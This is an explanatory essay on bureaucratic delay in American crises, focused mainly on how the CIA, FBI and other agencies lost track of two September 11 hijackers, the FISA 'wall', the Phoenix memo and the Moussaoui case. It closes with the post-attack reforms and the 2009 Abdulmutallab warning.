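# Bureaucratic delay in fast-moving crises, from September 11 and Hurricane Katrina to COVID-19 testing and AI emergencies

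## How the United States government responds to emergencies and how its delays can be measured

Bureaucratic delay is time that organizations lose in a crisis because of their own rules, divisions and habits. The best-documented cases come from three American crises. On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers from the terrorist group al Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people, after several agencies had each held information about parts of the plot for months. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina broke the levees that protect New Orleans, and buses took days to reach stranded residents. In the first weeks of COVID-19, early in 2020, most American laboratories had no working test that they could legally use. Many of the same agencies would respond to an emergency that began with an AI system, under much the same laws.

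### Cities, states and Washington

American disaster law works from the bottom up, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023) sets out. A mayor leads a city's response and, if the city's crews cannot cope, asks neighboring towns for help, and then the state. The governor leads the state's response and can borrow people and equipment from other states through a compact that all fifty have joined. The governor normally commands the state's National Guard, whose troops can search for survivors, hand out supplies and in some circumstances police the streets. Federal troops generally may not do police work.

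Federal help comes last, and mostly on request. The governor must conclude that the disaster exceeds the state's capacity, then ask the President for a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law. The governor must also specify which kinds of help the state needs and where. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the request and makes a recommendation to the President, who decides. This request-driven system keeps authority with officials who know local conditions, but it relies on governments that the disaster has hit to ask for help.

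The President does not always have to wait for a state to request help. According to *Related to Disasters and Emergencies*, a legal summary from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, the President can declare an emergency without a request where the federal government bears primary responsibility. The President may also speed federal help to a state that has made no specific request, if lives depend on it. Congress made that second power explicit in 2006, after Katrina.

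Eight federal bodies recur in the cases:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad and has no police powers.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and gathers intelligence inside the United States.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control.
- The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian military command, watches the continent's airspace and sends up fighters.
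- FEMA coordinates federal help in disasters.
- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created after September 11, handles border and transport security and has contained FEMA since 2003.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks and supplies tests to public health laboratories, the state and local laboratories that look for them.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests may reach patients.

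FEMA's future is unsettled. A presidential review council delivered its recommendations in May 2026, and bills in Congress propose changes ranging from making the agency an independent cabinet-level body to abolishing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026).

### What a lead agency can and cannot do

When several bodies take part in a response, one of them is supposed to be the lead agency, formally responsible for directing the rest. However, Robert Roller, a FEMA planning chief, points out in Domestic Preparedness that each department acts under its own statutes, which stop one cabinet secretary from directing the work of another. A lead agency therefore mostly coordinates and persuades. The well-known exception is the Stafford Act, which lets FEMA assign tasks to other departments and pay for them out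 of a disaster fund once the President has declared a disaster.

Presidents have issued directives to try to clarify who leads the federal response. A 2003 directive made the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incidents, to take charge if, for example, more than one department became substantially involved, but it left every other department's legal authority unchanged. A 2016 directive let the President name a lead agency, or let the agencies agree on one. The lead agency had to appoint a senior official, set objectives, find gaps, and speak to the public, but this directive created no new authority either. Roller adds that for years only a small group of departments received the 2016 text, so many of the people it bound could not read it.

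The response to the anthrax letters of October 2001, which killed five people and contaminated offices on Capitol Hill, shows how unclear leadership can cause delay. At a Senate hearing, Senator Barbara Mikulski asked who was in charge of the decontamination. Christine Todd Whitman, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, named the White House's Office of Homeland Security, then the local on-site coordinator, then, for the Capitol, the sergeants at arms of the two chambers. There was a written federal plan, but a 2002 study quoted by the Congressional Research Service found that participants were generally unaware of its usefulness. The study also found that the Capitol Police managed the first couple of days without a command structure, and that their board finally hired an outside consultant as incident commander. The consultant did well by all accounts, but the early confusion about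 who was in charge "tended to slow the response".

Different kinds of emergency also have different chains of command. Oil spill law works from the top down, with a federal officer directing the response, and the two systems conflicted during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the response, later complained about having to reconcile them during the disaster. For serious cyberattacks, a White House directive (2016) puts the Justice Department in charge of pursuing the attacker and DHS in charge of helping the victim.

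### What an emergency declaration changes

A declaration of emergency does not hand the President a general power to act. The Constitution contains no such power, as Elsea, Sykes and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*, explain. Congress has instead scattered particular powers through the federal code, and most of them wait behind one of three kinds of declaration. Lee (2021), in *Federal Emergency Declarations*, sets the three side by side:

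| Declaration | Who makes it | What it opens | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency | The President | Only those powers that the President names | No fund of its own |
| Public health emergency | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, for 90 days at a time | Grants and waivers of some health rules | Several health emergency funds |
| Stafford Act emergency | The President, generally at a governor's request | Federal aid to the places named | The Disaster Relief Fund |

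For the first of these, Elsea and colleagues counted 117 sections of law that a declaration can activate. The President must specify which ones he is invoking, so the declaration alone has little effect.

The Stafford Act has two main levels of declaration. An "emergency" is any occasion on which the President finds that states need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe. The President can declare one before a storm hits, but the aid is limited. A "major disaster" declaration makes much more aid available, including money to rebuild, but covers only natural catastrophes and fires, floods or explosions from any cause. These definitions can affect how the government responds to a crisis. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the state asked for a declaration and the President refused. The mayor of Valdez told Congress that officials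 had considered the spill a man-made disaster and therefore outside FEMA's authority.

Some emergency powers require two declarations to be in effect at once. The health secretary declared COVID-19 a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, but the broader waivers for hospitals and insurers also required a presidential declaration. *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021) records that this second declaration came on March 13, 42 days later, and that the secretary issued the waivers the same day. In early March, Congress had to pass a law so that one waiver, for remote medical consultations, could go ahead on the first declaration alone. The FDA's power to permit an unapproved test or drug through an emergency use authorization (EUA) requires a separate declaration.

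### Four delays

Any response has four stages, and each takes time. Somebody must notice the event, the news must reach a person who can decide, that person must decide, and others must carry out the decision. An invented fire shows how these four delays add up.

A warehouse's night guard reports alarms to a control room, where software sends reports to managers every 15 minutes. The manager on duty may call the fire department only after someone has seen flames, because false alarms cost money. A contractor holds the key to the gate.

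| Time | What happens | Delay that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | A fire starts in a storeroom | |
| 2:06 | Smoke reaches the detector in the corridor and the alarm sounds | Noticing: 6 minutes |
| 2:07 | The guard phones the control room | |
| 2:08 | The operator files a report | |
| 2:15 | The software sends the report; the manager reads it at once and sends the guard to look | Passing on: 9 minutes |
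| 2:22 | The guard, who has run both ways, confirms flames | |
| 2:23 | The manager calls the brigade | Deciding: 8 minutes |
| 2:30 | The engine reaches the locked gate | |
| 2:35 | The contractor opens it | |
| 2:37 | Water reaches the fire | Carrying out: 14 minutes |

No one in this example works slowly, yet the warehouse burns for 37 minutes before water arrives. The reporting schedule added seven minutes, the search for flames another seven, and the locked gate five. Without these three arrangements, the same people working at the same pace would have had water on the fire at 2:18. Telling the staff to hurry would have helped much less, because the report would still have gone out at 2:15 even if the guard and the operator had each worked twice as fast.

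Delays in real crises are harder to measure because each crisis involves many decisions with overlapping timelines. An official may also receive a correct report but not act on it because they don't believe it. It seems best to end the second delay when the news reaches someone with the authority to act, and to count time spent doubting or confirming it as part of deciding, so that doubt isn't mistaken for slow delivery of the news.

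### Which delays are bureaucratic

A response can be slow for reasons other than bureaucracy. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, identifies failures "in imagination, policy, capabilities, and management". These amount to ignorance, a leader's choice, a lack of means, and poor organization, and the chapter gives an example of each. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not analyze how terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon. General Hugh Shelton, then the most senior US military officer, developed as many as 13 options for striking al Qaeda and recommended none of them. NORAD could barely keep any bases on alert. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had records that would have helped identify a future hijacker, but its staff saw their job as answering other agencies' questions, and no one had asked them about him.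 The commission compared this system to a hospital full of specialists with no attending physician.

As a rough test, a delay is organizational if the same people, with the same information, equipment and orders, would have acted sooner under a different rule or division of work. The delay with the intercepted records meets this test. The delay at the alert bases does not, because a better rule would not have put a fighter on a runway. In the warehouse, the reporting schedule is an organizational cause of delay, while the badly placed smoke detector is an equipment problem.

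The test does not always separate causes cleanly, though. A shortage of equipment often results from an earlier budget decision, and poor organization can keep people uninformed. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004), the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew", because it had no effective way to capture and share what agents learned in its 56 separate field offices. When an agent there acted in ignorance, both missing information and poor organization were to blame, and singling out one cause would be artificial.

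Bureaucratic delays can also come from rules that serve a purpose. The limits on FBI intelligence work, which later caused delays, go back to the 1970s, when congressional investigators disclosed that the bureau had spied on Martin Luther King and many others, and the attorney general wrote guidelines in response. The length of a delay is also a poor guide to the damage it did. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism adviser in 2001, pressed for months for a stronger policy against al Qaeda, yet he told the commission that adopting his advice at once would not have prevented the attacks.

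### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what historians have on who knew what and when comes from official inquiries, which were written with hindsight and differed in reach and motive. The 9/11 Commission had the widest reach. Its five Republicans and five Democrats subpoenaed the FAA and the Defense Department, and with their staff they reviewed more than 2.5 million pages and interviewed more than 1,200 people. Neither party could control the report alone, and all ten members signed it. They also stated that they did not aim to assign individual blame, which must have made agreement easier but leaves some personal decisions less sharply judged. The House committee on Katrina was more partisan. Republicans ran it under a Republican president, and Democratic leaders declined to appoint members. Its report, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), concedes that the committee got less access to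 White House documents and staff than it had hoped for. The report still blames the administration's Secretary of Homeland Security at length, and that finding deserves extra weight because it went against the committee's partisan interest. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can demand their own department's records and question its employees, but most cannot compel testimony from people who have left. Agencies' reviews of themselves are the least reliable, since an agency that lost time has a strong incentive to blame an earlier delay at another agency. For all of these bodies, a time stamp on a log, an email or a recording is better evidence than an official's memory of the day.

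## The search for two known suspects and two FBI warnings before September 11

In January 2000, the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected terrorist, had an American visa. In March, it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Both men lived in the United States under their own names, but the FBI did not send out a request to find them until two weeks before the September 11 attacks, in which al-Mihdhar helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon. In the summer of 2001, an agent in Phoenix also warned FBI headquarters about extremists at flight schools, and agents in Minneapolis tried but failed to get a warrant to search the laptop of a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui.

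The congressional Joint Inquiry's *The Attacks of September 11, 2001* and the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* trace what the agencies did and where the two suspects were.

| Date | What the agencies learned or did | What the two men did |
|---|---|---|
| January 5, 2000 | The CIA has a copy of Mihdhar's passport and visa | Mihdhar arrives in Kuala Lumpur |
| January 15, 2000 | The CIA is looking for them in Thailand | They land in Los Angeles |
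| March 5, 2000 | CIA headquarters learns of Hazmi's flight | They are living in the San Diego area |
| June 2000 | | Mihdhar leaves the country; Hazmi stays |
| June 11, 2001 | CIA and FBI staff meet in New York | Two days later Mihdhar gets a new visa |
| July 4, 2001 | | Mihdhar lands in New York |
| August 21–22, 2001 | An FBI analyst finds the March 2000 cable; immigration officials confirm Mihdhar's return | |
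| August 24, 2001 | Both names go on the watchlist | Mihdhar tries and fails to buy a ticket for September 11 |
| August 28, 2001 | FBI headquarters sends New York a search request | |
| Early September 2001 | One agent checks local records | Mihdhar buys his ticket with cash |

### From Kuala Lumpur to Los Angeles

In late 1999, while looking for plots against the millennium celebrations, intelligence agencies noticed two men who were planning to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. The men had indirect links to a group that seemed to have supported the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. While one of them, Mihdhar, was traveling, the CIA obtained a photocopy of his passport, which showed his full name and a US visa valid until April 2000. He met Hazmi, the second man, and other al Qaeda members between January 5 and 8, 2000.

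The CIA could have put Mihdhar on TIPOFF, the State Department's watchlist, so that officials would stop him if he applied for another visa or reached the border. It could also have told the FBI that he could enter the country. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later told the Joint Inquiry that his officers had all the details they needed to watchlist Mihdhar but stayed focused on the surveillance. Less than a month before the surveillance, the agency's Counterterrorist Center had reminded every field office of its duty to nominate suspected terrorists for the list.

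An FBI officer on loan to the CIA drafted a message to the bureau on January 5, but nobody sent it. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), the draft was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing. CBS News, reporting on a Justice Department inquiry, said the drafter needed approval from the deputy chief of the CIA's bin Laden unit and never got it. Both accounts may be true, since a manager can hold back a draft that needs editing. In either case, a clearance step stopped the message.

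On the same day, another CIA officer cabled colleagues that the FBI already had Mihdhar's travel documents. The inspector general's team could neither confirm this nor rule it out, and the Joint Inquiry found no record of the visa information at FBI headquarters. But anyone who read the cable had reason to think the FBI had been informed.

After the meeting the men flew to Bangkok, where the CIA could not get people into place in time to follow them. On March 5, a CIA station told headquarters in a cable marked "Action Required: None" that Hazmi had gone on to Los Angeles. The next day another station wrote that it had read the news with interest, and nobody did anything further.

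Tenet testified that nobody had read the cable in March, and that no officer at the Counterterrorist Center remembered seeing it. The 9/11 Commission found that several people in the bin Laden unit had opened it when it arrived. The commission's version seems more reliable, since Tenet relied largely on memory. The CIA Office of Inspector General later found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel between January and March 2000. It blamed excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement. Seventeen of the officers it cited responded jointly in the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report* (2005), complaining of an unexplained change between an earlier draft and the final version.

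Many people read about a suspected terrorist's trip to America and did nothing. To explain why, a CIA official whom the 9/11 Commission calls "John" said the CIA played zone defense, with officers covering regions, while the FBI played man-to-man, with an agent following one case from beginning to end. After the CIA lost the trail in Southeast Asia, its desk officer moved on to other work, and by March no one was responsible for the case.

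### Finding the trail again

In October 2000, al Qaeda suicide bombers attacked the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. The following January, a source who worked with both the FBI and the CIA was 90 percent certain that a surveillance photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, a senior al Qaeda figure who had helped direct the bombing. Mihdhar had therefore met one of the men behind the attack the FBI was investigating.

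FBI investigators did not learn of this identification until after September 11. Their colleague was in the room with the source, but the source spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer usually did not stop to translate. The officer's full account went into internal CIA reports that the FBI could not see. Tenet and his counterterrorism chief told Congress that the FBI had known of the identification from the beginning. The 9/11 Commission concluded that it had not, based on documents that the drafters of that testimony had not seen.

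In May 2001, as warnings of an attack multiplied, "John", then on loan to the FBI, reviewed the old cables and saw that Mihdhar had held a visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. But he was focused on Malaysia and did not ask whether either man was in the United States. His questions led to a meeting in New York on June 11 between FBI agents on the Cole case and three visitors from Washington. "Jane", an FBI headquarters analyst, showed the agents three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs. The agents asked why anyone had followed and photographed the people in them, and where the other pictures were.

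Jane knew little about the pictures. She had found National Security Agency (NSA) reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, which the agents would have recognized from their work on the embassy bombings. But the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office, so she kept quiet. "Dave", a CIA analyst, knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight but did not volunteer either fact. He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar got his new visa two days later.

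"John" had asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to reread the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. She began on July 24, found the March 2000 cable on August 21 and saw at once what it meant. The next day, she and Jane learned from the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) that Mihdhar had come back on July 4. They asked for both men to be put on the watchlist, and both were added on August 24. According to the Joint Inquiry, Mihdhar and another hijacker tried to buy tickets for their September 11 flight that same day but failed because an address could not be verified.

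Jane took charge of the search inside the country. She drafted a request to the New York office on August 23 and phoned an agent there to warn him, but did not send the draft until August 28. She wrote that she wanted the office to start as soon as possible, but she labeled the request "Routine", which gave it 30 days to respond. The bureau also had a "Priority" label for information needed within 24 hours and an "Immediate" label for urgent matters.

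The FBI gave the job to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He started a few days later, checking New York criminal and driver's license records and the hotel that Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles, where Mihdhar had first landed.

Of the four delays, the delay in passing on the news accounted for most of the lost time. From January 5, 2000, about 595 days passed before people who could start a search inside the United States knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and had used it. They then took about a day to decide that somebody should find him. That left 19 days to carry out the decision, five of which passed before the request was sent. A faster search in New York would have helped, but far less than an ordinary message from the CIA in January 2000.

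### The wall as written and as believed

More experienced people wanted to help with the search. An agent on the Cole criminal case read Jane's request and asked to join, but she told him the wall kept him out. She also thought he had to destroy his copy of the request.

The wall grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, under which a special court approves wiretaps and searches aimed at foreign powers and their agents. FISA warrants do not require the usual evidence of a crime. To stop the government from using them as a shortcut in ordinary prosecutions, courts required that their "primary purpose" be foreign intelligence. If prosecutors appeared to be directing an intelligence investigation, a judge might exclude the evidence, and the FISA court might refuse the next warrant. In 1994, Justice Department officials worried that this might happen in the case of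 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested for espionage.

In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued written procedures regulating contact between FBI intelligence investigators and prosecutors. But the procedures also required the FBI to tell the Justice Department's Criminal Division about signs of a serious federal crime, and they did not restrict what one FBI agent could tell another.

According to the 9/11 Commission, the barrier grew much higher in practice. The Justice Department office that presented warrant requests to the FISA court made itself the gatekeeper for sharing with prosecutors, and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's requests if the bureau went around it. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper". Agents came to believe that they could not give any FISA material to criminal investigators, and later that they could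 not share any intelligence with them, even if it had not been obtained under FISA.

New restrictions then made this belief more plausible. In 2000, the FISA court learned of errors in about 100 applications, many of which misdescribed the separation between criminal and intelligence agents. The court began requiring people who read FISA material to sign a statement that they needed its approval to pass the material to criminal investigators. One former unit chief said staff called the statement "a contempt letter". The NSA had to mark any intelligence that came from FISA surveillance. Checking each report would have slowed delivery, so the agency restricted all its counterterrorism reports to the FBI. This got the reports to headquarters sooner but made them harder to pass to the agents who needed them.

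Mary Jo White, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, complained in 1995 that the new procedures created unnecessary walls and were "very dangerous". Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that the FBI was sharing less than the rules allowed. On August 6, 2001, the deputy attorney general reminded the bureau in writing that it had to notify prosecutors of signs of a serious crime. Still, an analyst seemed to have more reason to fear for her job if she shared too much than if she shared too little.

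The Cole agent asked Jane to get a legal opinion. She reported that the FBI's national security lawyers would allow only an intelligence case, and that only intelligence agents could attend any interview of Mihdhar. The agent wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die", and Jane replied that she had not made the rules.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that she had misunderstood them, and that everyone involved was confused. The FBI wanted Mihdhar because of his possible connection to the Cole bombing, which it was already investigating as a criminal case, so the agent could have looked for him under that case. The NSA had also approved sharing its information with the agent, so he could have used everything the FBI knew. Because of the misunderstanding, the investigators who knew the most about al Qaeda and about finding suspects were kept out of the search.

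This delay clearly meets the test for an organizational cause, because the same people could have put an experienced squad on the search on August 28 if they had read the same rules correctly. A change in the law was not strictly necessary. A lawyer with the authority to settle the question and a few minutes to look at the Cole file might have been enough.

### The Phoenix memo

On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters and to the New York office about students at civil aviation schools in Arizona. An unusual number of them had come to the attention of investigators. One had pictures of bin Laden on his apartment wall and had told Williams that American forces were legitimate targets. Williams suspected that bin Laden was sending people to train for careers in aviation so that they could later attack it, and he made four recommendations:

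- The FBI should compile a list of civil aviation schools.
- Field offices should establish contact with the schools in their areas.
- Headquarters should discuss the theory with other intelligence agencies.
- Headquarters should seek authority to obtain visa information on people coming to attend such schools.

Nobody acted on the recommendations in Williams's memo before September 11. He had addressed it to the heads of two headquarters units, one for bin Laden and one for other radical Islamist groups, but neither saw it in time. The FBI's computer system alerted only the employee to whom a clerk had assigned the task, and that employee had to remember to check for the alert. Anyone else named on a memo had to search the system for their own name. The FBI's New York office took no action, and the FBI did not pass the memo to FAA headquarters.

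Williams wanted analysis, and the bureau had few people to do it. He did not address his memo to anyone in the division that studied long-term patterns. A colleague who had helped him choose the recipients later explained that the division was nearly defunct by then. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) lists the lack of an effective analytical program among the FBI's main weaknesses. Dale Watson, the bureau's counterterrorism chief, told the 9/11 Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts looking at the bin Laden threat instead of two.

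The memo was less prophetic than it may now appear. Williams was thinking mainly of bombs on aircraft, like the one that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, and several of his subjects were studying engineering or maintenance. The commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but it thought the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously a month later. That seems plausible, because the unit for other radical groups also handled the Moussaoui case, and its chief did not see the memo until after the attacks.

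### Moussaoui and the "foreign power" test

Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, started training on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota on August 13, 2001. He barely knew how to fly and said he did not want to be a commercial pilot. The Minneapolis FBI opened an intelligence investigation two days later. Its agent learned that Moussaoui had $32,000 in a bank account that he could not plausibly explain, and that he became agitated when asked about his religion and his travels near Pakistan. The agent suspected that he was planning a hijacking. The INS arrested Moussaoui for overstaying his visa, which ended his flight lessons.

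The agents now wanted to search his laptop. A criminal warrant required probable cause of a crime, and headquarters thought the evidence was too weak. Because of the wall, headquarters also believed that if agents sought one through the local prosecutor and failed, the FISA court would suspect them of using an intelligence warrant as a second try.

The Minneapolis agents therefore asked for a FISA warrant. To get one, the FBI had to show probable cause that Moussaoui was an agent of a "foreign power", which the law defined to include international terrorist groups as well as governments. The target had to have a knowing connection to the group and be acting on its behalf, not just sympathize with its aims.

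On August 22 and 27, French officials supplied information connecting Moussaoui to Ibn al Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya. The FBI's Minneapolis office, FBI headquarters and the CIA argued over whether Khattab's rebels were close enough to a terrorist organization to count as a "foreign power" under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The FBI's national security lawyers decided that they were not and declined to submit a FISA application. An ordinary application took weeks or months, but in an emergency the FBI could prepare one in hours or days.

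The dispute stayed at too low a level in the FBI. A headquarters agent complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor said he was doing so to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent replied that this would not happen. On August 27, the acting head of the Minneapolis office called supervisors at headquarters, but chose not to go above them to Michael Rolince, who ran international terrorism operations. Rolince had heard about the case only in two hallway conversations, as something the Minneapolis office might call to complain about. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone had briefed Watson or the acting FBI director, Thomas Pickard.

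Tenet, the director of central intelligence, knew more about the Moussaoui case than Pickard, the acting head of the FBI. On August 23, Tenet received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no al Qaeda connection and considered it an FBI case, so he did not raise it with the White House or Pickard. FBI headquarters did not send a summary to the FAA and other agencies until September 4, and the summary left out the case agent's belief that Moussaoui meant to hijack a plane. The Minneapolis supervisor sent his agent to the local FAA office to fill in the gaps, apparently without result.

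At least one witness had evidence that would have settled the dispute. Ahmed Ressam, an al Qaeda trainee caught in December 1999 on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport, was cooperating with American investigators. After the attacks, the FBI learned that he recognized Moussaoui from the Afghan camps.

The FBI had also asked Britain for information about Moussaoui, who had lived there. Its London office hand-delivered the request on August 21, mentioned it on September 3 as an aside after a meeting about something more urgent, and sent a written update on September 5. British officials did not give the case priority among their many other terrorism inquiries. After the attacks the FBI asked again, and the British immediately assigned intelligence collectors to the case. On September 13, they received new intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda training camp and passed it on the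 same day.

The commission judged that either piece of information would have broken the deadlock over the warrant. The British answer came 23 days after the first request and two days after the renewed one. The shock of the attacks must explain some of that difference, and no procedure could have created that urgency in August. But a request from the head of the FBI would surely have carried more weight than an aside after a meeting.

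### Foreign warnings and domestic agencies

While agents argued over these cases, senior officials were receiving more warnings of a major al Qaeda attack than ever before. They acted quickly overseas. The State Department closed its embassy in Yemen, the Navy moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, and operations against al Qaeda cells involved 20 countries.

The government did far less at home. On July 5, Richard Clarke of the White House met officials from the INS, the FAA, the FBI and other domestic agencies. The officials remembered being told not to spread what they heard, and took this to mean that they could brief their bosses but not warn their field offices. A White House staff member recalled telling them to do what they could with the information within the secrecy rules. The INS representative asked for a summary she could share with field offices, but never received one.

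Part of the difference is that most of the warnings pointed to threats abroad. The 9/11 Commission also saw a gap between the agencies. Those with foreign responsibilities watched for attacks on American interests overseas, while domestic agencies waited for signs of terrorist cells already settled in the United States. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack targets there, as Mihdhar did. The overseas agencies also had experience and practiced responses, but the domestic agencies had no plan and nobody told them to make one.

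Senior officials assumed somebody else was handling the domestic terrorist threat. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, understood that the FBI had told its field offices to step up surveillance of suspected terrorists. The FBI could find only an April message, which did not mention a domestic threat or order any surveillance. Attorney General John Ashcroft assumed the FBI was doing what was needed. Rice's deputy said neither he nor Rice had thought it was their job to coordinate domestic agencies.

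On August 6, President George W. Bush received an intelligence article titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". It was the 36th item on bin Laden or al Qaeda in his daily briefings that year, and the first about a possible attack inside the country. He remembered being heartened that the FBI had 70 related investigations under way. No White House meeting followed to discuss the threat. The version sent to a wider group of officials the next day left out the references to hijackings and the 70 investigations.

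The CIA also missed a connection within its own headquarters. In the spring it received reports about a man called Mukhtar, who was evidently planning something with a senior al Qaeda figure. In June it learned that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, later identified as the chief planner of September 11, was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On August 28, the day the FBI sent out its search request, the bin Laden unit received a cable reporting that Mukhtar was Mohammed's nickname. The CIA had assigned Mohammed's case to a branch that specialized in catching fugitives, so no unit was responsible for analyzing new information about him.

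### Could better coordination have stopped the plot?

The simplest change would have been to watchlist Mihdhar earlier. If he had been on the list before June 2001, the State Department might have refused him a visa or an inspector might have turned him back on July 4, a possibility the CIA Office of Inspector General also raised. By August 24 the list was of little use, because both men were inside the country and airlines did not check domestic passengers against it. The FAA's separate no-fly list had 12 names, while the TIPOFF watchlist had some 60,000. The longtime head of the FAA's civil aviation security division told the 9/11 Commission that he first heard of TIPOFF at the commission's January 2004 hearing.

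Keeping Mihdhar out of the country might not have stopped the attacks, however. Ramzi Binalshibh, who belonged to the same Hamburg circle as three of the pilots, failed four times to get an American visa in 2000, according to the Joint Inquiry. Another member of the circle also failed to get one, and the plot continued without them. United Flight 93 had four hijackers, one fewer than each of the other planes, and they still took control of it.

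Arresting the two men could have damaged the plot more than refusing a visa. Many FBI witnesses said that, even if they had found Mihdhar, they could only have followed him onto the plane. The 9/11 Commission disagreed, saying the government could have held both men for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the Cole case. Questioning them and tracing their money and travel might have led to other hijackers, and their detention alone might have derailed the plan. The commission added that, even if investigators had begun on August 23, they would have needed luck as well as skill to find the two men by September 11.

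A full investigation of Moussaoui might also have connected him to Binalshibh, who had sent him money, and through Binalshibh to the center of the plot, but this would have required fast and extensive help from Germany. The commission thought there was a simpler possibility, that publicity about Moussaoui's arrest and a possible hijacking might have made the plotters stop. Overall, it concluded that the searches might, with time, have produced a breakthrough. The CIA Office of Inspector General was similarly cautious, finding neither a "single point of failure" nor a "silver bullet".

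Amy Zegart, a political scientist, puts much more weight on organization. In *Spying Blind* (2007) she identifies 23 occasions when the CIA or FBI might have disrupted the plot, and argues that the same structural weaknesses explain why the agencies missed these chances. She also looks at a dozen major studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the attacks. Of their 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies, 268 led to no action. In her account, replacing a few careless officials would have achieved little, because agencies resist change from within, politicians gain little by forcing it on them, and the division of power in Washington makes reform easy to block.

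Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, doubted that reorganization would help. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he argued that surprise attacks often succeed even against competent governments, because defenders face far more possible threats than they can guard against and the important clues stand out only afterwards. He also feared that putting one person in charge of intelligence would reduce useful competition between agencies.

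Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, made a different objection in *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011). He argued that the commission had played down years of general warnings about al Qaeda from the intelligence agencies, and that its reforms reflected public demand for change more than a real diagnosis of the problem. Pillar was defending former colleagues, but the volume of warnings in 2001 gives his point some support.

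Posner's argument fits the Phoenix memo well, since the memo was one speculative theory among a great many reports, but it fits the Mihdhar case poorly. By January 2001, Mihdhar was a known associate of the man behind the Cole bombing, and the evidence that his companion had flown to California was in a CIA file. One analyst working in her free time found it within a month. Zegart therefore explains persuasively why the agencies lost so many opportunities, but that does not mean that using any one of them would have prevented the attacks.

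### The reforms and a second test in 2009

Congress lowered the wall within weeks of the attacks. The Patriot Act of October 2001 required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of a FISA warrant and expressly allowed intelligence and criminal investigators to coordinate. In 2002, a special appeals court ruled that neither FISA nor the Constitution had ever required the wall's restrictions.

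Reorganizing the agencies took longer. In 2003, the government set up a Terrorist Screening Center to combine different agencies' watchlists. In December 2004, Congress created a director of national intelligence to oversee the intelligence community, a job the head of the CIA had previously done while also running that agency. The new director had more influence over budgets, but the Defense Department kept day-to-day control of several of the largest agencies. The same law made the National Counterterrorism Center permanent, where analysts from different agencies could see one another's reports.

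On November 18, 2009, a prominent Nigerian banker told officials at the US embassy in Abuja that he feared his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had fallen under the influence of extremists in Yemen. The embassy reported the warning the next day, and the National Counterterrorism Center entered the son's name in its central database of about 550,000 people. Staff judged that they had too little information to add him to the much shorter lists of people who faced extra screening or were barred from flying. The no-fly list then had about 4,000 names. Someone had also misspelled his name, so the State Department did not notice at first that he held a valid US visa. Intelligence agencies also had separate reports that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack.

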